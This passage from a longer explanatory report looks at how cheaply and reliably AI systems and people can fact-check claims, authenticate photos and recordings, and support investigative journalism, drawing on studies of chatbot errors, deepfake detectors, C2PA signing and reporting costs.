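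Formal methods could still help with the calculations in empirical research, for example by preventing duplicated observations like those the Institute for Replication found. A researcher could state formally that no person appears twice in the final dataset and have an agent prove that the code ensures this. But the proof could not show whether respondents had reported their incomes truthfully.

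## Can AI fact-check public claims cheaply and correctly?

Many public disputes are about events, such as whether an airport has started charging for its toilets, and these can't be settled with a proof checker. Fact-checkers investigate such claims and publish a verdict. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published more than 643 checks in 2025.

### What a fact-check involves

People really did share videos saying that passengers at major British airports would have to pay £10 to use the toilet. Full Fact reported that Heathrow and Gatwick had both confirmed this was untrue. A check like this has about seven steps. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a similar sequence for automated systems.

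| Step | In the airport example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the claim | Decide whether the videos are spreading widely enough to matter | Search and judgement |
| Make it precise | Ask which airports, from when, and for whom | Judgement |
| Find earlier checks | See whether anyone has already looked into it | Search |
| Trace the source | Find the first video and whatever it relied on | Search, if the source is online |
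| Consult records or experts | Read the airports' websites, then ask the airports | Search, then new information |
| Give a verdict | Decide whether two denials are enough | Judgement |
| Publish | Write the article and link the evidence | Writing |

Only the airports' replies are new information. Without them, a checker could search the airports' websites and find no mention of a charge, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the search could miss it. The websites are also unlikely to rule a charge out, since airports rarely announce fees they don't plan to introduce.

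Hassan, Adair and colleagues, in *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* (2015), estimate that a typical article takes about one day to research and write. At the $600 a day assumed earlier, Full Fact's 643 checks would cost about $386,000 in labour. The time varies a lot from claim to claim, and checkers sometimes spend an hour on a claim before finding that someone else has already checked it.

Fact-checkers see far more claims than they can check, so choosing well which ones to check saves a lot of labour. AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (October 2026). Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* analysed 112 such items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. It also estimated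 that 66 of the 112 had little or no potential to contribute to harms such as riots, scams or bad health decisions.

A charity that could recognise those 66 in advance could skip more than half of this work, though the 112 items are a snapshot, not a random sample. Recognising them is getting harder. *VEX-Bench* found that language models can write false articles that look worth checking because they make specific claims and cite real agencies, and that these articles may use up time that checkers need for others.

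### Searching and judging

Search was already cheap to automate in 2024. Google DeepMind's SAFE system split a chatbot's long answer into single facts, ran Google searches on each one and judged whether the results supported it. It cost 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. But the annotators were crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers, and Google's results can support a false claim.

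Newer agents cost about as much: the 20-cent checks in *VEX-Bench* were the work of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search.

How well an AI system checks claims depends heavily on the information it can find. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet. The best setup scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts. The researchers concluded that the models were limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. That seems right, but a model given a summary of PolitiFact's article on a claim probably only has to recognise the claim and repeat the verdict. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well models would check claims that nobody has checked before.

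Judging a claim against evidence is also difficult. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a checker that receives the evidence along with the claim. The checker breaks the claim into parts and gives each part to more than one independent reader. It scored 79.5 out of 100 on a standard test, matching the best published system. If it is right 79.5% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, a "supported" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which raises a 50% probability that the claim is supported to only about 80%.

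Some of those apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the answer key. *DeepFact* (2026) is a test made from claims in long AI-written research reports, and it took over 400 hours of expert work to build. The first round used about two thirds of those hours, but only 60.8% of the verdicts were correct on a small set of claims with known answers. Three rounds of auditing raised the figure to 90.9%. So one expert verdict on a difficult claim is weaker evidence than it seems, and AI scores that rely on such verdicts may be too low or too high.

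The article also needs an editor. In the CheckThat! competition, systems receive a claim, the professionals' verdict and the source documents, and must write an article that cites the sources accurately and covers all the evidence. *GauntletScore* cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up) of 6.5% to 19.2%.

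### Eighty-two photographs overnight

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes what a well-built agent can do with these steps. Mike Caulfield, who has worked on automated fact-checkers for eight years, tuned his newest agent on a couple of hundred examples and ran it overnight on 82 photographs posted on X. Some were fake, and some of the genuine ones had false captions. The checks were almost finished by morning.

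One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005. Everything it used was online, but a person would have needed a lot of patience or luck to think of checking the release date.

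Many of the other 81 were easier. The agent often found that a photograph was a variation on an old fake, or one that somebody had debunked ten years earlier. Caulfield says this is normal, because most fact-checking is finding and reusing old explanations.

He concluded that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. He expects the profession to thrive, and says that humans still need to validate the agent's checks.

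His evidence for their quality is thin because he built the agent, judged the results himself and gave no error rate. Even if an outsider had reviewed all 82 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an organisation that publishes 643 checks a year would publish about 23 wrong verdicts.

Validating the checks also costs more than running the agent. If a person needs ten minutes to follow the links in each check and confirm the reasoning, validating all 82 would take nearly 14 hours and cost about $1,000, or $12.50 each. That is about 60 times the 20 cents that an agent's check costs in *VEX-Bench*, but only 2% of the cost of a full day's work. Agents therefore probably do save money on claims like these, where a reader can confirm the answer by looking at what the agent found.

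### Asking a chatbot

Far more people ask a chatbot than read a fact-checker's article. On X, anyone can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Volunteers on X also write short corrections called Community Notes. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

*Fact-check?* (2026) compares Grok's replies with volunteers' notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Volunteers had written no note on 84.4% of the posts, and only 968 posts displayed one. When a note did appear, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the two systems in a sample of 69,157 posts.

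Community Notes also can't be used to tell readers that a post is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, 27.3% of all their notes on those posts, but X displayed none of them because its scoring code excludes such notes. So when somebody doubts a true claim on X, Grok's reply may be the only verdict other readers see. Whether that reply establishes anything depends on how often Grok is right.

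Chatbots have probably become better at rejecting well-known falsehoods. In an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ChatGPT repeated false claims 40% of the time, Google's Gemini 17% and Anthropic's Claude 10% (beSpacific, *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*). A year later, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different falsehoods, so they don't measure how much chatbots improved.

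New falsehoods are a harder test. In February 2026 Full Fact (2026) began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini neutrally worded questions just before it published its own checks, so that its answers were not yet online. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the failure rate is unknown, but the errors are still useful for seeing what goes wrong.

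Of the 39 errors, 33 came before Full Fact published its check, and 27 of those 33 concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini treated a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences.

After publishing its articles, Full Fact asked the chatbots again. Several gave the right answer and cited the article. All those that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves, but some chatbots still gave wrong answers about other claims. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly said he was not the mayor.

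OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The second objection matters because a model that cannot open a picture has to rely on the caption. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's checks were already online.

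In Full Fact's other trial, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. These were ordinary factual and civic questions, such as what the voter ID rules are. The models answered many of them reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the answers were presumably on official websites, which would explain why the models did better here than with pictures.

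### AI that writes Community Notes

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write Community Notes. People still rate the notes, so AI has made them easier to write without replacing the step that gets them accepted. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, so they are reporting on their own product. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed. X now shows 86% more notes a day than it did before AI writers started.

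The system discards most of its own work. Over four weeks its largest source of candidates supplied 682,889 posts. The main stages reduced that number as follows:

| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Posts that users had questioned or reported | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that the post could earn a note | 116,649 |
| The writer drafts a note | 76,787 |
| Other models let a draft through | 8,981 |
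| Raters find a note helpful and X shows it | 946 |

The first filter discards 83% of the posts but keeps about three quarters of those that later received a successful note from a human. AI seems to choose which claims to check fairly well, though a post counts as worth a note here if the note is likely to win over raters.

The main limit is now the supply of volunteers to rate notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer therefore monitors early ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail. It accounted for 52% of the notes shown while using only 22% of all ratings.

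Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, particularly on the right. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but most of the human notes came earlier and collected more ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

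Raters said the AI notes were more neutral and cited better sources, but a note can be rated helpful, sound confident and have good links and still be wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of the AI notes. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which fits the picture errors in Full Fact's trial.

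### Where AI checks go wrong

Breaking news is hard to fact-check because the evidence doesn't exist yet. An answer within a minute has to rely on what people have already posted, and early posts are often wrong. When people posted video of a building fire in Glasgow as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv, Grok and ChatGPT both placed it in Tel Aviv. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) cites a study of more than 130,000 X posts about the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, in which Grok routinely failed to tell real footage from AI-generated footage. Miller and colleagues report that notes written by people often do best on fast-changing topics, and 30% of the posts with a successful note had no AI proposal.

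Other facts may never appear online unless somebody asks for them. Full Fact needed the restaurant chain Toby Carvery to confirm that it was not giving away free meals to people who liked a Facebook post. An agent could email the company too, but a company that answers a well-known charity may not answer thousands of automated requests. In *VEX-Bench*, some fabricated articles cited real agencies for claims that the checking agent could not confirm or refute without an expert or unpublished data. An agent should report such a claim as unresolved, and readers should not take that as a sign that the claim is false.

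A claim can also go wrong in its wording. One of Caulfield's 82 posts showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened and said the brace had caused his death. The agent's check, to which Caulfield added a watermark test, found that AI had made or altered the picture, that Kennedy did wear a brace, and that a medical review describes the brace's role in his death as disputed. A single verdict of "true" or "false" would have misled readers about at least one of these points. Chatbots often handle such distinctions worse. In Full Fact's ten-week trial, several models described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

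Qazi (2025) found that smaller models were more confident and less accurate than larger ones, and that models did worst on claims in languages other than English and claims from poorer countries. Organisations with little money tend to use smaller models, so their readers may get less reliable checks that are stated more confidently.

Asking a second chatbot helps less than it seems to, because chatbots can share the same mistakes. In 12 of the 33 errors that Full Fact recorded before publishing its checks, models from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer, probably because they had relied on the same false captions. If two chatbots each accepted one false claim in ten and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a hundred. If half of each chatbot's mistakes came from a shared source, both would accept about one in nineteen. The overlap may be larger on X,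 where the Community Writer drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, so a note that agrees with Grok's reply may add little evidence that the reply is correct.

AI can also use false articles as evidence in later checks. One Gemini model generated a claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and the links it cited as proof led to the kind of fake news stories that Full Fact debunks.

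### Who will produce the original checks?

Agents can do some original checks themselves, such as the Xbox release date, and there must be many other claims that nobody has checked even though the evidence is public. But the Ryanair answers improved only after a person had done the work and published it, and models reached the 0.90 score only with the help of work PolitiFact had already published. Community Notes also draws on professionals. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that notes about falsehoods already on record were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sites as other sources.

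Fact-checking organisations are losing funding. Watt and Riedlinger report that after Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, other platforms also withdrew funding and the number of fact-checkers fell. Full Fact says its relationship with a company that had been one of its biggest funders for three years changed abruptly.

Fact-checkers have poor financial incentives. If establishing that Heathrow will not charge for its toilets takes a day, Full Fact spends about $600, and any chatbot can then repeat the answer for almost nothing. Readers who get the answer from a chatbot may never visit Full Fact's website, see its name or donate. AI agents should reduce the cost of the search, which would let the same staff spend more time calling press offices and experts, as long as someone keeps paying them.

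## What does it take to show that a recording is genuine or fake?

Pictures and videos caused most of the errors that Full Fact recorded when it tested chatbots on new claims. Anyone who checks a photograph, video or sound recording has to establish both where the file came from and whether it shows what people claim. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton University, calls the first authentication and the second verification. The video of a Glasgow fire that people posted as a strike on Tel Aviv was a real recording with a false caption, so authentication alone would not have exposed it.

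### Evidence inside and outside the file

Editing a picture usually leaves traces in the file. A phone discards some detail when it saves a photograph, and a face pasted in from another photograph often has different compression or noise from the rest of the picture, which an examiner can map. This works less well on a picture generated entirely by AI, because the generator made every part in the same way and there may be no mismatched patch to find. AI classifiers trained on large collections of real and generated images use subtler patterns, but these patterns differ between generators, so a classifier can miss images from a generator that was not in its training data.

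A trace in the file shows at most that someone processed it, perhaps for an innocent reason. Finding no trace is only weak evidence that a recording is genuine, because the search may have missed one.

Comparing a recording with outside evidence can give a firmer answer. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a 2024 guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how the Ukrainian fact-checking group StopFake exposed a fake video of a general denouncing President Zelensky. The group traced it to a genuine video from the year before, to which somebody had added false images and sound. StopFake also shared a supposed recording of President Biden with several Americans, who noticed that the voice mispronounced "patriot".

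One such discovery can expose a fake, but showing that a recording is genuine takes many matching details. Suppose a video shows an explosion in a city. An examiner can compare the buildings with satellite pictures, the shadows with the claimed time and the clouds with local weather records. The more likely a forger would have been to get a detail wrong, the more a match counts as evidence. Footage of the same explosion from another angle is usually much better evidence, if the two people filming had no connection.

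### Provenance records and watermarks

A camera or program can also attach a provenance record to a file when it creates the file. The record is signed information about where the file came from and how people edited it. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera calculates a short code that would change if anyone altered a single pixel, then signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is valid and the image has not changed. The signature does not show whether the photographer staged the scene or whether the caption is true.

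A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal that an AI generator hides in the picture or sound itself. Finding one is strong evidence that the generator produced or altered the file.

A missing watermark does not establish that a file is genuine. Companies add watermarks voluntarily (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026, *VendorBench-100*), and a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one. If a picture has a 50% chance of being fake, and a fifth of such fakes carry a watermark, finding no watermark lowers the chance that it is fake only to 44%. A missing provenance record is similarly weak evidence of fakery, because most cameras don't create one and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

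### What one flag is worth

Suppose 1% of the recordings on a platform are fake, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine ones. Of 10,000 recordings, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine ones, which is 495. So only 95 of the 590 flagged recordings, or 16%, are fake. A flag is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 19, but it only raises the odds that a recording is fake from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99.

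A second test with the same accuracy can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes:

| Recordings flagged by | Fake | Genuine | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Both tests, with independent mistakes | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Both tests, with half of false alarms shared | 90 | 254 | 26% |
| Both tests, with identical mistakes | 95 | 495 | 16% |

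Two tests might raise the same false alarm because, for example, both mistake heavy compression for editing. Two detectors trained on the same images may also miss the same fakes, so a checker gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as a search for the original video, than from a second similar detector.

The starting probability also depends on who is checking. A fact-checker who examines only suspicious clips, half of them fake, can be 95% sure a clip is fake after one flag from this detector. A platform that scanned every recording and deleted whatever the detector flagged would delete about five genuine recordings for every fake.

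### Detectors outside the laboratory

Few detectors are right 95% of the time on the files that people share. A detector scores each image, and its user chooses a threshold above which an image counts as fake. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested 12 detectors on real smartphone photographs, using 9,115 photographs for all but the slowest detector. Eleven of the detectors were published methods, and one was their own variant of a published method. Several detectors flagged 11% or fewer of the real photographs as fake when the thresholds were set using older AI images, but the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% when the same rule was applied to modern AI images.

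They also tested the detectors on a 2026 collection of real and generated images, with each threshold set to flag 5% of the real ones. The best detector caught 13.5% of the fakes. It was therefore 2.7 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image, so its flag would raise a 1% chance that an image is fake to less than 3%.

Only 212 of the 935,399 smartphone photographs in the full collection came from phones released in 2021 or later. Newer phones use AI to merge exposures and remove noise, which may make their photographs look more like generated ones to a detector, but the collection has too few such photographs to test this.

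Most video detectors tested in *DF26* (2026) also did worse on videos from seven recent generators than on an earlier benchmark.

Commercial services generally did better than free detectors in *VendorBench-100*, which compares 36 systems on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. A system that called every image fake would be right 79% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. The best service, Neural Defend, caught 77 of the 78 fakes it classified but wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images. Three other services flagged no real images but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.8, a general AI model, also flagged no real images and caught 35% of the fakes.

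Twenty-one real images are too few to measure false alarms well. A service that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence. The results are also hard to compare with earlier ones because the tests used different files. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024.

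### Free tools and trained investigators

Many journalists and police officers rely on free tools to detect fakes. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compares six of them. Three are forensic tools, which produce maps of compression and noise that a person must interpret. The other three are AI classifiers, which output a verdict and a confidence score. Two investigators with police experience ran the tests, and one of them also judged images using only zoom.

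| | Kind | Fakes caught | Genuine images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic tool | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic tool | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic tool | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 48% | 93% |
| Investigator | Eyesight and zoom | 94% | 93% |

The forensic tools often flagged harmless features, such as repeated patterns in a building or the effects of resaving a file, as signs of editing. A flag from InVID & WeVerify has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so it would raise the probability that an image is fake from 50% to 58%. A flag from FaceOnLive would raise it from 50% to about 90%. The comparison is rough because the forensic tools' results come from 100 images, and the classifiers' and the investigator's come from a different 150.

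All three classifiers also missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial program that generates talking avatars. Someone who checked one of these images with all three would get the same wrong result each time, which could look like confirmation.

The investigator classified 94% of the images correctly, compared with 79% for the best tool. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, and when they disagreed, the investigator was right at least 83% of the time. But these results come from one person, and the fakes came from older generators such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney v6. An investigator would probably do worse on current fakes, which have fewer of the mismatched eyes and odd teeth that helped identify many of these images as fake.

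Practitioners have mixed views of detection tools. For *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, Mac Dermott (2026) surveyed 59 people who work in or study digital forensics and cybersecurity, 46 of them in the United Kingdom. Fourteen called the tools ineffective and nine called them reasonably effective, while most of the others gave mixed answers or had no experience of them. Mac Dermott's slides list 21 people who had worked on no deepfake cases and seven who gave a number above zero, the highest being ten. Most respondents (86%) had no guidance on deepfakes from their employer or did not know of any.

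### The cases that reach WITNESS

Journalists and fact-checkers with little access to good tools can send suspicious recordings to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts that the human rights organisation WITNESS launched in 2023. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that 64% of the force's cases were audio, 31% video and 5% images. Detection tools, including some of the most advanced, gave no reliable result in 36% of cases. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as examining the file's metadata or tracking the accounts involved.

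Experts often struggle to judge a recording because they receive a poor copy. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video that seemed to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture. Its resolution was so low that the detection models reached no conclusion. Another clip, of Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran, was a recording of a monitor playing security-camera footage. Each copy removes metadata and blurs the traces that detectors rely on. Many detectors also look mainly for signs of fakery in faces, so they are little use on footage of explosions or fires.

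The experts also reported that tools were less accurate on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because they had not been trained on these languages. Experts who did not speak the language had to rely on the tools and could not spot a false alarm.

Some cases needed a person to explain the tool's result. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video used as legal evidence against protesters. Experts explained that it had detected ordinary edits, because someone had blurred parts of the video and drawn a red circle around a detail. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, was genuine by studying its rhythm and grammar. One team generated an AI version of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice to compare with a suspicious recording. That method needs samples of the person's real speech, so it is harder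 to use for someone who rarely speaks in public.

This expertise is scarce. In its pilot, the Response Force had about 40 experts, who analysed dozens of clips and investigated six in depth. An automatic audio detector cost almost $20 a month in 2024, but a person still has to interpret an uncertain result. The magician who made the fake call from President Biden that went out before New Hampshire's 2024 primary said it cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes. At the $600 a day assumed earlier, one day of an examiner's time costs 600 times as much.

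Sometimes a checker has less than a day to judge a recording. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of an opposition leader appeared just before the two-day campaign silence that the law requires before a vote. A two-day analysis would not have been ready until election day, and the silence limited what journalists could publish before then.

### The liar's dividend

About a third of the Response Force's cases are genuine recordings that somebody has called fake, according to a comment WITNESS (2026) submitted to Meta's Oversight Board. The advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend. Saying "it's AI" takes no effort, while building a positive case that a recording is authentic takes deeper technical analysis and knowledge of the local context.

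In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how much politicians gain by falsely calling real scandals fake, using five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal. Some then read a statement from the politician falsely calling the story fake, while others learned that the politician had not responded.

When participants read a written report, the false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw the false claim. The claim also won over some supporters of the other party. When participants watched a video, the claim raised support in only one of four comparisons, in November 2022, just after an election, when the politician's statement blamed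 opponents. The claims did not reduce trust in the media.

The evidence on whether people believed the lie is less clear. Only the fifth experiment, which used a more precise question, showed that they did. In it, 44% of participants who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false denial. A further experiment showed that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain, but someone has to do one each time.

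A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants who read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, but their trust in the media was no lower.

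The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one uses an apology as the comparison and the other uses silence. A politician who apologises admits the offence, which probably lowers their ratings. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap between the two groups, so much of the gap may come from the ratings lost by admitting the offence. But both sets of experiments took place before video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 appeared in 2025, and people may now find it easier to believe that a damaging video is fake.

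### Signing files when they are made

A provenance record moves much of the work of checking a picture from the people who doubt it to the person who takes it. A newsroom might need an hour to examine an unsigned photograph but could check a signature in seconds. But the photographer has to own a camera that signs its pictures and use it before anyone knows which pictures will matter. A news photographer might buy such a camera, but a passer-by who films an explosion probably doesn't have one.

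Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a C2PA signature when the photographer takes the picture. It can also check that the subject was three-dimensional, since a camera would otherwise sign a photograph of a fake on a screen. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened the service to individual photographers in December 2026, though they need a licence. The service covers only still images, so it could not have helped with the audio and video that made up 95% of the Response Force's cases.

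Phones could make signing much more common. Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud computers then develop the picture and sign the result. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) notes that this makes Apple, not C2PA, the source of trust. Developers objected that a user could photograph a screen, and that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on its own cloud.

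Some of the people who most need to prove that their recordings are genuine also most need anonymity. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, welcomed Apple's feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). He and his colleagues began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. A signature could help someone who films soldiers there prove that the footage is real, but it could endanger them if it revealed who held the phone.

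The signature is also only as secure as the device. Buchanan (2026) reports in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that people can forge C2PA camera signatures on Android phones.

Adoption has been slow and uneven, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a photograph is fake. If 2% of genuine photographs carry a signature and no fakes do, a missing signature raises a 1% chance that a photograph is fake to 1.02%. If 90% of genuine photographs carried one, it would raise that chance to about 9%. Fakes would be easier to spot, but genuine pictures from people with older or cheaper phones would look more suspicious, and politicians could dismiss them more easily.

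## What do investigative facts cost, and which parts of an investigation does AI make cheaper?

A signed photograph can show that a bomb hit a school but not who ordered the strike, and the people who know may have good reason to keep quiet. The economist James Hamilton studied the costs of investigative reporting in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). In CJR's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017), he defines such reporting as original work on substantive issues that someone wants to keep secret.

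Investigators, unlike people looking up an obscure fact, often face someone who is trying to hide the answer. The Xbox release date that Caulfield's agent found was hard to think of checking, but nobody was trying to remove it from the web. Someone with a secret can shred a ledger, threaten an employee or plant a false document. Hamilton notes that a government agency can raise a reporter's costs by resisting requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. Refusing a request usually takes much less work than fighting the refusal.

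Concealment also makes an unsuccessful search less informative. If a search of a company's untouched files would find a bribe, had there been one, four times in five, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that there was no bribe by 5. If the company has cleaned its files, so that the search would find a bribe only one time in five, finding nothing multiplies those odds by just 1.25.

### What an investigation costs

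Hamilton examined some 12,000 entries to a prize competition for investigative journalism from 1979 to 2010. The average story took six months to produce.

One of Hamilton's examples is "Losing Track", a 2008 series in the News and Observer, a North Carolina newspaper. It reported that between 2000 and 2008, courts had convicted 580 of the state's probationers of killing someone. The series cost $216,500. Hamilton estimates that each dollar produced $287 in net benefits during the first full year of the reforms that followed, or about $62 million. Only 6% of the state's households paid for the printed newspaper, so most people who benefited had not helped pay for the reporting.

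In Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, Hamilton calculates such a return. The Washington Post's "Deadly Force" series, about shootings by the city's police, took at least nine people about eight months and cost $487,000 in 2013 dollars. The police then tightened their rules on shooting and expanded their training, and the number of people they killed fell from 12 in 1998 to four in 1999. Hamilton values each of the eight lives at $9.2 million, a figure that federal regulators use, and subtracts $4.2 million for the extra training. That leaves $69.4 million, or over $140 for each dollar the Post spent.

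This calculation assumes the series caused the whole decline. Shootings had surged when the police hired many new officers and introduced a new pistol, so shootings might have fallen anyway as the officers gained experience. But even if the series prevented only one of the eight deaths, it returned about $10 for each dollar spent. The typical investigation probably returns much less than Hamilton's two examples, since just over 1% of the prize entries led to a new law.

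ProPublica's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the non-profit, a large newsroom devoted to investigations, spent $51.3 million in 2025, including $32.6 million on pay and benefits for its news staff. It has a little over 180 editorial staff, so that is about $180,000 each, and six months of one journalist's time costs about $90,000 before travel, rent or lawyers. Smaller projects can cost much less. The Post and Courier, a South Carolina newspaper, printed a "What it cost" box with each story in its series "Uncovered". The first story cost $38,000 in staff time, records fees and travel, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*.

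### From a leak to a story

In 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that American technology companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police state* describes the three-year investigation.

The investigation began when a freelance journalist, Yael Grauer, obtained a database and over 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. Reporters checked whether the leak was genuine by looking up phone numbers from it and comparing its contents with public information. Chinese corporate records then showed that Landasoft had been a reseller of IBM's police analysis software. A whistleblower had also taken classified documents out of China, and three outside experts judged them authentic.

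The reporters spoke to more than 100 sources, including dozens of current and former officials, executives and engineers from China. Most of these insiders would speak only anonymously because they feared for themselves and their families. Chinese authorities tracked down some of the reporters and took them in for questioning.

AP used a language model to search the leaked documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use*. Nobody knows how long the project would have taken without the model, but searching documents could not replace persuading a frightened engineer to talk.

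Before publishing, reporters also ask the subject to respond. IBM and other companies told AP that they had complied with all laws and export controls. A reply can correct a mistake, and sometimes the reaction is evidence. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes how the news site Futurism asked a publisher about its suspicious authors. The publisher deleted dozens of author profiles and later admitted that the names did not belong to real people. Asking also warns the subject, so a reporter should save copies of the evidence first.

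Editors and lawyers then decide whether the newsroom could defend the story in court. ProPublica spent $1.6 million, about 3% of its budget, on insurance, legal work, accounting and banking in 2025. That figure presumably leaves out the pay of its two staff lawyers. The threat of a lawsuit also raises costs by giving editors a reason to demand more corroboration.

### Searching the Epstein files

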